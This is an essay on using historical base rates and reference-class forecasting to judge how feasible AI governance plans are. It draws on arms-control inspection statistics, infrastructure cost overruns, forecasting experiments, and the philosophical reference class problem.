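# Judging AI governance plans by the historical base rates of what they require

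## What does it mean to judge a plan by base rates?

A governance plan for advanced AI is a published proposal for what governments, companies or international bodies should do about AI systems more powerful than today's. Judging such a plan by base rates means listing what institutions would have to achieve for it to work, finding out how often institutions have achieved comparable things before, and estimating the plan's chances from those frequencies.

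Most people who write these plans want to prevent harm from superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task, but they disagree about which harm matters most. In *AI 2040*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Thomas Larsen and five co-authors expect the current race between companies to end in human extinction or in a tiny group holding power permanently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts more weight on war between great powers and on small groups using AI hackers and AI virologists to cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty.

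Researchers at nonprofits and universities write many of the detailed plans, but governments and companies write them too. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a post published the day after *AI 2040*, links to rival proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the White House. Larsen also lists the alternatives that might compete with his group's plan: a halt to all frontier development, limits on each country's stock of AI chips, a single international project with everyone else held well behind it, and strict domestic regulation followed by diplomacy.

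All of these plans would require governments or firms to do something they have strong reasons not to do. A halt works only if rival states agree to stop, find a way to check on each other, and keep to the deal when one sees a chance to pull ahead. Friedman makes this complaint about the AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Washington and Beijing may fear the same disaster and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who inspects sites with military links, and how to divide the gains. Friedman thinks the concessions that would attract China are the ones the United States is most likely to refuse.

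An institutional feat, or feat for short, is one thing a plan needs institutions to achieve, stated precisely enough that someone can count past attempts at it.

### Base rates, with a kitchen

Suppose a couple want a new kitchen in time for a party six weeks away. Their builder plans one week to strip the room, two for pipes and wiring, and two to fit the units, with one to spare. If they judge the date from this schedule, they are taking the inside view, judging a case by its own details. To take the outside view, they would ignore the schedule and look at how similar jobs went. The builder has fitted 20 kitchens and finished 6 of them within six weeks. Those 20 jobs are the reference class, the set of past cases that the couple treat as comparable to their own. The base rate is the share of the reference class in which the outcome occurred, here 6 in 20, or 30%.

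A base rate is accurate only if its denominator includes every case in which the event could have happened, whether or not it did. If a builder's website shows only the six kitchens finished on time, a visitor who counts them will get an on-time rate of 100%.

The base rate also depends on which cases the couple count. Say that 8 of the 20 jobs left the walls where they were, and that 5 of those 8 finished on time. The couple are not moving any walls, so 63% looks like the better guide. But it rests on only eight kitchens, and if one of the five had finished late, the rate would be 50%. The couple might reasonably start from 30%, move up because their job is simpler than most, and settle on about 50%. Starting from the record of similar cases and adjusting for known differences is called reference-class forecasting, and psychologists and project planners have studied how well it works.

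The party also needs an oven. If the shop delivers 90% of its ovens on time, multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. That is correct only if the two events are unrelated. If the builder orders the oven, a builder organised enough to finish on time will probably also get the oven there on time, so the real chance is nearer 50%.

### The four steps

The method for a governance plan is the kitchen calculation with harder data.

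1. List the feats. Write down everything that institutions must achieve for the plan to succeed, including what its authors take for granted. Nobody can count past cases of "international cooperation". Anyone with a list of treaties can count the ones in which two rival powers limited a weapon that both were building.
2. Find the past cases for each feat, failures included. Failures are harder to find, because a treaty leaves a text behind and an abandoned negotiation may leave very little.
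3. Work out the rate, then adjust it for known differences between the past cases and AI, giving a reason for each adjustment.
4. Combine the rates into an estimate for the whole plan, allowing for the ways in which success at one feat makes another easier or harder.

### One feat, worked through

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Many other plans include something similar. One feat to judge by base rates is therefore that the United States and China each admit inspectors from an international body to their largest data centres. "Verification" would be too loose a name for this feat, because it covers any means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement,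 and satellites can do some of that without anyone entering a building.

Arms control is the obvious place to look for past cases. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University in Sweden analysed 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. This suggests that inspection is far from automatic, but the figure is a share of weapons, not treaties, so it doesn't give the rate for this feat.

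An earlier analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) is more relevant because it covers who does the inspecting. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and use an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. In treaties among many states, the institutional share is 47.4%. The base rate for institutional inspection therefore differs about tenfold between the two reference classes, and AI governance plans don't fit neatly into either. An agreement between Washington and Beijing resembles the first class, but if other countries join, as most people who write such plans hope, it resembles the second.

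Neither figure has the right denominator. The two shares for two-state treaties add up to 100%, so the count seems to cover only treaties that have inspectors of some kind. It certainly leaves out negotiations that collapsed before anyone signed. The 47.4% figure measures how often states that have already agreed to inspection delegate it to an institution, which is a much easier feat than the one on the list. The 4.9% figure is also fragile, because it represents at most six treaties if it comes from the same 128 agreements.

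Some adjustments lower the estimate. States that let inspectors in can later shut them out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) records that Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023 and that Syria used chemical weapons while a member of the treaty that bans them. AI is also worth far more to an economy than nerve gas is. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats the difficulty of separating military AI from commercial AI as the most important barrier to an agreement, because a state that restricts one must restrict the other.

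Other evidence raises the estimate. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems failed badly. It expresses cautious optimism about verifying limits on AI that takes very large amounts of computing power. This is evidence about whether inspection works once states accept it, but it is little help in judging whether they will accept it.

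The IAEA is the most awkward case for judging plans by base rates. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the control that states gave it by voluntary agreement as unprecedented. A forecaster in 1950 who counted earlier examples would have found none, and a forecast of zero probability would have been wrong. The paper's explanation for the exception is that the states concerned believed nuclear war would be intolerable without such agreements. Anyone judging an AI governance plan by base rates has to include a comparable belief about AI among the plan's conditions, and look for evidence of how often governments come to hold such fears and act on them.

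When a plan requires a treaty and then inspections, the relevant base rate for inspections is how often states that have signed a treaty admit inspectors. Multiplying the chance of a treaty by an admission rate that already includes failed talks counts the difficulty of reaching a treaty twice.

### What it is good for

The most likely use of base rates is to compare plans. Larsen complains that most proposals are too abstract for anyone to tell how good they are. Listing the feats each plan requires puts very different plans on a common scale, and the comparison can be more reliable than the estimates behind it. Suppose two plans both need a US-China treaty, but one also needs foreign inspectors and the other a jointly owned laboratory. The chance of the treaty is a factor in both estimates, so it cancels out when we compare them. To rank the plans by feasibility, we only need to know whether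 states that have signed are more likely to accept inspectors or a joint laboratory. Base rates do not measure which plan would do more good if it succeeded.

Base rates can also show which requirement is least likely to be met. Suppose a plan has six requirements, and given that the earlier ones are met, five are each 90% likely and one is 5% likely. The whole plan has about a 3% chance of success. Making one of the easy requirements certain raises that to 3.3%, while raising the hard one from 5% to 10% doubles the original 3% to about 6%. People tend to work on the parts of a plan they know how to do, and a table of base rates makes the other parts harder to overlook.

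A reader may also miss the assumptions behind a plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of many ways of checking on AI developers. Every rating assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the paper calls its assumptions very optimistic. A "high" rating mostly means that no major technological hurdle stands in the way. A reader who remembers the rating but forgets the condition will think the mechanism far more likely than the paper suggests. The four-step method counts that political will as a feat too, so we have to ask how often governments have mobilised like that, and how often they did so before a disaster rather than after it.

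The historical record may also affect whether a plan succeeds. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that states will trust treaty conditions that have worked before and avoid those that have failed. If so, negotiators will also be judging plans by rough base rates.

### Single analogies and written scenarios

Most historical argument about AI governance uses one case or a few. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval race had continued for four years after the First World War, and in Leicht's account the treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concludes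 that AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets may suit a regime like the nuclear one, while low-risk AI may suit a looser model like the internet's.

Analogies like these are good for working out how to do something. The draft treaty on superintelligence sensibly borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 the idea of leaving the details of inspection to later agreements. According to the draft, the reasons for expecting the agreement to work are separate and often specific to AI. But one case cannot show how often an approach works. Leicht may be right about 1922, but to know how much hope to draw from it, we would need to look at the other arms races in which money ran short, including any where no treaty followed.

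Adding more case studies does not automatically make a sample representative. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a compilation for students, covers nuclear arms control, the adoption of electricity by armed forces, and environmental agreements. The editors chose these cases because they are instructive, so they are a poor sample for estimating base rates.

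The other rival is the detailed scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible, concrete story in which the proposal makes the world better, checking at each point what happens next and whether every actor is following its incentives. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. Calls for retraining displaced workers, for instance, rest on an analogy with earlier automation, and the story stops being plausible once the AI can also do the jobs the workers were supposed to move into. The exercise also exposed a mistake in the group's own draft, in which the United States and China agreed to a pause when much of the technology for verifying one did not exist. The group then added a crash programme to build it.

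Writing a scenario is a good way to discover the feats a plan requires, and often better than making a list, because events in a story happen in order and a missing prerequisite leaves a gap. It is a poor way to find out how likely those feats are. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a scenario has to follow one path, and that it would be awkward to write mid-story that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It also warns that people rate an event as likelier once they have imagined it in detail. Counting past cases partly corrects for this, but it can miss prerequisites. For example, a count can give a base rate for inspections without showing that the inspectors' equipment will not be ready in time.

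A member of the AI Futures Project, replying to a reader who doubted that governments act rationally, wrote that needing a major actor to act significantly against its incentives counts against a plan but doesn't necessarily rule it out. A base rate gives some idea of how much this should count.

### Who uses it already

Nobody appears to have set out all four steps together as a way of judging AI plans. Researchers in the field do use the outside view, but mainly to predict when advanced AI will arrive. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, has a category for such forecasts, including some that compare the time and money spent on AI with what other research fields needed to reach their goals. It lists historical case studies of technology governance separately, as a source of lessons.

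Researchers have gathered some of the historical evidence needed to judge plans this way. Some have counted how often the US government controlled the development of major inventions, and political scientists have studied how long treaties survive and how often states leave them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes how long arms control took. Chemical weapons were used on a large scale in 1915 but not comprehensively banned until 1993, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons. The paper predicts that AI will allow less time, but notes that this is a conjecture, whereas the historical intervals are observed.

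## Have base rates improved forecasts of large projects and political events?

Reference-class forecasting grew out of advice to the American military on how to use expert guesswork. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that people rely on their impression of the case at hand, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and give too little weight to the record of similar cases. For example, an editor will judge a new manuscript by its author, style and plot and neglect how well novels of that type usually sell.

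The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost, even when the planner remembers earlier projects that overran. Kahneman and Tversky reported it among scientists, writers and engineers repairing power stations, and it often persisted when underestimating carried a penalty. Part of the explanation is that planners dismiss each possible mishap as unlikely, although the chance of at least one can be high. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent possible mishaps at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A governance plan that depends on many separate achievements has the same weakness.

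Their remedy also limits how far a forecast may depart from the base rate. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type average 4,000. Shown two manuscripts, the editor picks the better seller 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting one gives 0.6, so the forecast should move 60% of the way from the average to the editor's estimate: 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. An editor who picks the better seller only half the time should predict 4,000 for every book. By this rule, anyone who wants to put a treaty's chances well above the base rate needs a record of predicting which negotiations will succeed, and few people have one.

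Forecasts that stay close to the average will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, such as the founding of the IAEA. Kahneman and Tversky anticipated this objection and replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. They also conceded that some problems are essentially unique, such as predicting when a cure for leukaemia will arrive, and that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

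Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed over-optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which relies on the details of the case at hand. Kahneman had made this mistake himself while designing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team members each guessed when they would finish, and their guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. This case is weak evidence for the outside view, which relies on the outcomes of similar cases. Kahneman himself, in the McKinsey Quarterly, called the accuracy of the outside view in this case "surely a fluke".

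### What large projects cost

Better evidence came from construction. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested that forecasters could compare very different projects by predicting the percentage overrun instead of the cost. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) measured that percentage for 258 transport projects, comparing each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%. Roads overran least, by an average of 20.4%, while bridges and tunnels overran by 33.8% and rail projects by 44.7%.

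Promoters complain that comparing a project's final cost with its approved budget is unfair, because projects change after approval. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light railway, gained better crossings and new fences that were not in its budget. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors answered that promoters routinely leave such things out at first to make the total look small. They concluded that lying explains the underestimates better than error does, since honest mistakes would produce overestimates as well and would shrink with experience.

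*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) extended the data to 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. It had cost figures for 1,603 of these and benefit figures, usually for the first year of use, for 786.

| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Benefits delivered, as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 89% |
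| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 42% |
| Rail | 264 | 40% | 66% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 81% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 94% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 99% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 96% |
| Roads | 869 | 24% | 96% |

(For dams, the text of the paper gives 85%, not 96%.) Forecasters did not improve over the 86 years. The Channel Tunnel was a typical case. Its builders had promised that trains would run by June 1993 at a cost of £4.9 billion, but the cost was on course to reach at least £10 billion (Buehler 1994). Flyvbjerg and Bester report that more than five years after the tunnel opened, passenger numbers were 45% of the forecast for the opening year.

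Flyvbjerg and Bester also offer an explanation based on selection. If governments build only the projects that look good on paper, they will tend to pick ones whose costs were underestimated by chance, even if the estimators are honest and not overly optimistic. Similarly, someone who reads twenty governance plans and backs the one that sounds most feasible may pick one whose difficulty was underestimated.

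### From past overruns to a budget

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how the British government used such records to set budgets. For roads, the reference class was 172 completed projects, of which 40% had cost overruns of no more than 10%, and 80% had overruns of no more than 32%. The government adds a percentage, called an uplift, to the planners' estimate, based on how much risk of overspending it will accept. The uplift is 15% for a 50% risk, 32% for a 20% risk, and 45% for a 10% risk. A £100 million motorway therefore gets a budget of £132 million if the government accepts a 20% risk.

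The shape of the distribution of cost overruns matters as well as the median. Planners who accept a 50% chance of overspending need to add 23% to the estimated cost of a bridge or tunnel, compared with 40% for rail. To reduce that chance to 20%, they need to add 55% for a bridge or tunnel, almost the same as the 57% for rail, because a minority of bridges and tunnels have very large overruns.

Planners may use a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the people behind the earlier projects did. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that an adjustment without objective evidence can reintroduce the optimism. The first recorded use of the uplifts, in October 2004, was on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about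 £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the figures for the Scottish Parliament, applied the 57% rail uplift and got £400 million. Arup thought even this was probably low because the scheme was at an early stage.

Evidence that the old estimates were bad doesn't show that reference-class forecasting works. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite eight publications as independent evaluations that confirm its accuracy, including one based on real project data that found it performed best for both cost and time. That is encouraging, but Flyvbjerg is the method's main promoter, and one of the eight publications is about geopolitical forecasting, not projects. Staying within an uplifted budget would also be weak evidence, since a bigger budget is easier to keep to. If the government has accepted a one-in-five risk of overspending, a fair test would check whether about one project in five still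 overspends. Flyvbjerg also worries that contractors will spend a reserve because it exists, which would make an uplift partly self-fulfilling.

### Forecasting conflicts

Building a road mostly repeats what people have done thousands of times, but governance plans depend on what governments decide when their interests clash, which experts are bad at predicting. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested whether past cases help. The researchers wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those already over, and emailed them to experts with three to six possible outcomes for each. Some experts predicted the outcome without further instructions. Others listed similar conflicts, scored each for similarity from 0 to 10, and said which of the possible outcomes it matched. The researchers used the outcome matched to each expert's highest-scored conflict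 as the forecast.

Unaided experts' forecasts were right 32% of the time and forecasts based on structured analogies 46%, compared with 28% for random guessing. The analogies were more accurate in seven of the eight conflicts. When an expert could think of at least two analogies and knew the closest one from direct experience, accuracy rose to 60%, though this was based on only 23 forecasts.

After listing the analogies, the experts also made their own predictions, which contradicted the analogies in 22 cases. In those cases, their predictions were right 25% of the time and the analogies 45%. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, high-confidence forecasts in a companion study of unaided judgment were right 28% of the time, compared with 41% for low-confidence ones.

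Green and Armstrong's experiment is the closest to judging a governance plan, but the resemblance is weak. Only one of the eight conflicts was between states, a dispute over a dam that the downstream country threatened to bomb. The others included a nurses' pay claim, a hostile takeover and a sit-in by artists. Analogies did best on the dam dispute, where 92% of forecasts made with them were correct, against 50% with the other method, but those figures come from only 12 and 8 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and listing analogies was more work, so the experts who did it may have been better forecasters to begin with.

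Green and Armstrong also pooled all 210 analogies and predicted, for each conflict, the outcome that most of them pointed to. This method is much closer to using a base rate, and it was right 40% of the time, which is better than unaided experts but worse than the single closest match. With only eight conflicts, the gap may be noise. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that a large pool of loosely similar cases beats a few close ones.

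### What the forecasting tournaments found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran much larger tests in a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events, mostly up to a year ahead. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers for it. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarises Tetlock's advice to start from the outside view and adjust cautiously.

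Some of the evidence for this advice comes from volunteers who took a short training course and recorded which of its principles they used for each forecast. The project graded forecasts by their Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities and what happened. Lower is better, and always answering fifty-fifty on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Forecasts that used comparison classes, the course's term for reference classes, averaged 0.17, while those that used the next-best principle averaged 0.26. But people use a comparison class when an obvious one exists, and those questions may be easier.

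The project also assigned volunteers to the training at random, which removes that problem. In each of the four years, the trained group scored 6% to 12% better than the untrained one after a course of no more than an hour. That is impressive, but it is hard to credit to base rates alone. In the first year, a third group learned to question assumptions and work through best and worst cases, much as the AI Futures Project recommends for policy proposals, and it improved by about as much as the group that learned to use base rates.

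The tournament questions also had short deadlines, while a governance plan may need a treaty to hold for decades. In Tetlock's earlier research, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance by about five years out, and he knows of no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious.

### From roads to treaties

The planning fallacy is the part of this evidence that carries over best to AI governance. A governance plan, like a building schedule, describes how things go right, and planners are as likely as engineers to neglect the other ways events could unfold. It is therefore reasonable to expect planners to overestimate how feasible their plans are. The size of this bias is harder to measure. Flyvbjerg could compare projects' estimated and final costs, but few negotiators write down their odds of success before they start. A base rate for treaties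 can therefore replace a planner's estimate, but it can't correct one the way an uplift does.

A base rate drawn from few cases is also much less precise. If 34 of 172 road projects overran by more than some amount, the true rate is probably between about 14% and 26%. If 2 of 10 attempts at some kind of treaty succeeded, the same calculation gives a range of about 3% to 56%. That range is too wide to settle most arguments about a plan, though it would still count against a plan that assumed success.

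Flyvbjerg's records also leave out projects that were never finished, because they have no final cost. The omission matters little for forecasting what a completed motorway will cost, but a base rate for treaties has to include abandoned attempts. In this respect, the curriculum expert's rough memory that 40% of the teams gave up is more useful to a governance forecaster than the data on all 2,062 projects. One motorway is also a fair guide to the next, but the Washington Naval Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty differ in their parties, weapons and means of enforcement, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count them together at all.

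## How is a plan broken into parts, and which past cases count?

The Washington Naval Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both count as cases of states agreeing to limit a weapon. Only the naval treaty counts as a case of rivals agreeing to limit their own weapons, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly binds states that had no nuclear weapons. A forecaster therefore has to decide exactly how to word each thing a plan requires before looking up past cases.

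### Writing down the feats

A usable feat specifies who must do what, by when, and for how long. "International oversight of AI" specifies none of these. A usable version would be "By the end of 2030 the United States and China each admit foreign inspectors to their largest data centres, and keep admitting them for ten years." The deadline means that agreements that took decades to negotiate don't count as successes, and the duration excludes agreements that lapsed too soon. Inspections under the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia began in 2011, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. That treaty counts as a success if a plan needs inspectors for five years, but as a failure if it needs them for thirty. Planners often leave out the duration. For example, if a plan calls for a halt until somebody solves a technical problem, nobody knows how long the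 halt must last. The forecaster should then work out the rate for several durations.

To find out whether a feat has substitutes, the forecaster can remove it and see whether the plan could still work. A plan to cap computing power needs some way to detect cheating, but foreign inspectors, satellites or devices fitted to the chips might each provide it. If the forecaster lists all three as requirements, the plan will look much harder than it is. They should be listed as alternatives under one requirement, "each side can detect a large violation". Each alternative must be able to do the job, though. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't see what the chips inside are computing.

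Because the method multiplies the rates together, counting the same requirement twice lowers the estimate too far. Speed and fear are both easy to count twice. If a forecaster counts as successes only the treaties that rivals concluded within five years, the rate already reflects the deadline, and a separate item for "the agreement comes quickly" counts it again. Or suppose a plan needs a treaty, a new agency and a licensing law, and governments will do none of these unless AI frightens them. The forecaster should list the fear once, then estimate the other three from how often frightened governments have done such things.

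People can also skew the estimate by choosing how many parts to split a plan into. An opponent can split "the Senate ratifies the treaty" into a hearing, a committee vote, a debate and a floor vote, until the product of the base rates is tiny. A supporter can merge the whole plan into "the great powers cooperate", so that only one base rate applies. A reasonable rule is to split a step only if the historical record lets us count each part separately.

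A short list also makes it easier to think through how the feats affect each other. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, makes this point about a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield. The study used five variables, such as the speed of AI development and the number of leading developers, which gave 486 possible combinations, but Hua and Belfield mostly judged the variables one at a time. That can mislead. For example, most people might prefer advanced AI to arrive in twenty years instead of five, but prefer five if making it safe turns out to be easy. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for working through combinations by hand at about four to six variables.

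A plan can depend on facts as well as feats. For example, whether superintelligence can be made safe is an engineering question, and past treaties give no evidence about it.

Six feats recur in plans for governing advanced AI:

- **Limits between rivals:** competing powers agree to cap a technology that both are building, and keep to the cap.
- **Inspection:** a state lets foreigners check sensitive sites on its territory.
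- **International bodies:** states hand ownership or control of something valuable to a shared organisation.
- **State control:** a government takes over, or closely directs, the private firms developing a technology.
- **Restraint by developers:** firms or states hold back a useful technology that they could build.
- **Speed:** institutions do the above in a few years, before the technology becomes too dangerous.

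### One feat at three levels of generality

A plan might require China to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. There are no past cases of exactly this, so the forecaster has to restate the requirement more generally, and there are many ways to do so.

| The feat restated | Past cases that count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state lets foreign officials inspect something on its territory | Checks on civilian nuclear sites, chemical plants and airlines, in almost every country | Thousands of cases, and a rate near 100% |
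| A state lets foreign inspectors into militarily important sites under an arms control agreement | Visits to missile bases and chemical weapons stores, plus agreements whose parties refused inspection | Dozens of agreements, and a rate well short of 100% |
| A great power lets foreign inspectors into sites where it is racing a rival to develop a technology | Arguably none | Zero, or no rate at all |

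All three descriptions fit the proposal. The closest candidate for the last row is probably the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Each side posted inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories, but they had already agreed to stop making those missiles, so the race was over.

The first row is nearly useless because it consists mostly of inspections that burdened the host very little. The last row describes the proposal best but contains no cases, which is a reason to adjust the middle row's rate downwards.

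A single word can matter as much as the level of generality. Almost all two-state treaties with inspectors count as successes if the inspectors just have to be "foreign", but only 4.9% do if the inspectors must come from an international body.

A forecaster could also count only China's own past decisions, a class that overlaps all three rows. For example, China has admitted international inspectors to chemical plants since it joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 1997.

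### The reference class problem

Philosophers have known about this difficulty since the nineteenth century. The logician John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen and men with tuberculosis have different survival rates, and nothing about Smith makes one of them the right class to use.

Many philosophers treat the reference class problem as an objection only to the theory that defines probability as the frequency of an outcome in a class. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it also affects rival theories, including those that define probability as a degree of belief, whenever they are informative enough to guide decisions. Hájek answers that a probability is always relative to something. Smith has one probability of survival given that he is English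 and another given that he has tuberculosis, and there is no further fact about which is the true one. Hájek concedes that this does not solve the practical problem. An insurer selling Smith a policy still has to choose one probability to use, and so does a government choosing between plans for AI.

The usual practical advice comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who recommended using the narrowest class of cases with reliable statistics. An insurer can follow it by collecting records of fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis. When two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap, Reichenbach thought the only remedy was to gather some. That remedy is mostly unavailable for AI governance, because researchers can't produce more cases of great powers opening their data centres.

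### Reference class tennis

The same difficulty comes up on internet forums about AI. In Yudkowsky (2010), *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side of an argument picks the class that favours it. His example was an AI that improves itself. One forum user had put this in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which had allegedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, after each of which growth sped up, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky's own candidates were the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggest that almost any forecast will be too conservative. Whatever happens, one of the three could say afterwards that it resembled the class they chose.

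Yudkowsky accepts base rates for predicting when a student will hand in homework. If the student handed in the last three essays a day or two before the deadline, the next will probably come in then too, whatever the student says, because the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Few governance questions pass that test. It works better as a way to decide how far to trust a rate than as a strict rule, which would exclude base rates for almost any political question. That seems too harsh, given that loosely similar conflicts helped Green and Armstrong's experts.

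Yudkowsky also suggested stripping off the labels and listing the underlying events to see how much they imply about the new case. This is good advice for anyone using a category such as "arms control". Hanson, replying in the comments, objected to the charge that he was trying to end the discussion and said that inside and outside views differ only in degree. He argued that both rely on abstractions, so we should compare how well each abstraction has served people who used it before.

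*Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020) raises a more awkward objection. Choosing a reference class requires a prior idea of what makes events similar, and that idea comes from the details of the case. If so, the outside view depends on an inside view. I think this is right, but it does not make the exercise pointless, because a disagreement about which treaties resemble an AI treaty is narrower and easier to argue about than one about whether the plan feels realistic.

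Psychologists and forecasters mostly recommend using several reference classes. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice to look at the statistics for more than one class. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, proposed saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose it.

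When reference classes give different base rates, the difference can also show the forecaster what to check next. Suppose states usually admit inspectors after giving up a weapon but rarely while still building it. The forecast of whether China would admit inspectors then depends on whether the treaty would end the race or only slow it, which the forecaster can check in the plan.

A forecaster who uses several reference classes can still pick all of them to suit a conclusion. Forecasters can make this harder by choosing the classes before counting cases, publishing the weight they give to each class, and reporting the highest and lowest rates alongside the average.

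### How much the choice can matter

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff followed most of this advice on a different question, how likely superhuman AI is to wipe out humanity or take over its resources. The paper assembled dozens of reference classes, including other extinction threats, past inventions, product recalls and the effect of humans on other animals.

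One quantity was the share of the world's resources that a newly dominant species controls in its first fifty years, adjusted for the speed at which an AI might act. Even for humans, this share depends on how it is measured. People use about half of the world's land, but they and their domesticated species make up only 0.016% of the mass of living things. It is also unclear whether humans are the right reference class. Other apes are intelligent too but have not taken over, so Freitas-Groff also divided the human figures by the number of great ape species (8) or primate species (about 450).

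The resulting estimates ranged from about 8 in 100 billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean, the ordinary kind of average, was about 6%. Their weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, was 0.014%, about 400 times lower. The two differ because very high estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, while very low ones pull down a geometric mean. For example, the unweighted arithmetic mean of 40% and 0.004% is about 20%, but their geometric mean is 0.4%.

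The arithmetic mean makes sense if one reference class is right but the forecaster doesn't know which. The geometric mean makes more sense if every class is a noisy measurement of the same thing, with errors as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low. For a governance feat, the arithmetic mean usually fits better. China will treat AI inspectors either like inspectors of chemical plants or like spies at a weapons laboratory, and the average of the two rates, weighted by how likely each attitude is, gives the overall chance.

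Part of the range looks like an error. Dividing 0.016% by 8, 450, 4 and 72 in succession and then halving the result gives exactly the lowest estimate. Those four numbers count ape species, primate species, ape genera and primate genera, and the study presents them as alternative divisors. Dividing by 450 alone and then halving gives about 2 in 10 million. The study also reports a weighted average of 30.5% for a set of figures whose minimum is 34.3%, which is impossible if the weights add up to one. Freitas-Groff called the work rough and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and change the weights, and publishing the inputs this way makes such mistakes possible to find.

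Even with the lowest estimate corrected, the highest is almost 3 million times larger. Freitas-Groff concluded that there is a lot of room for reference class tennis, but did not think this defeated the exercise, because some classes are more plausible than others and the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a given answer. Only the class of large animals that died out after humans arrived gave a chance of human extinction well above 50%, and no other class came near 50%.

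Governance feats should produce narrower ranges, because their rates come from counts of actual decisions. A rate calculated from 128 arms control agreements is either zero or at least 1 in 128, or 0.8%.

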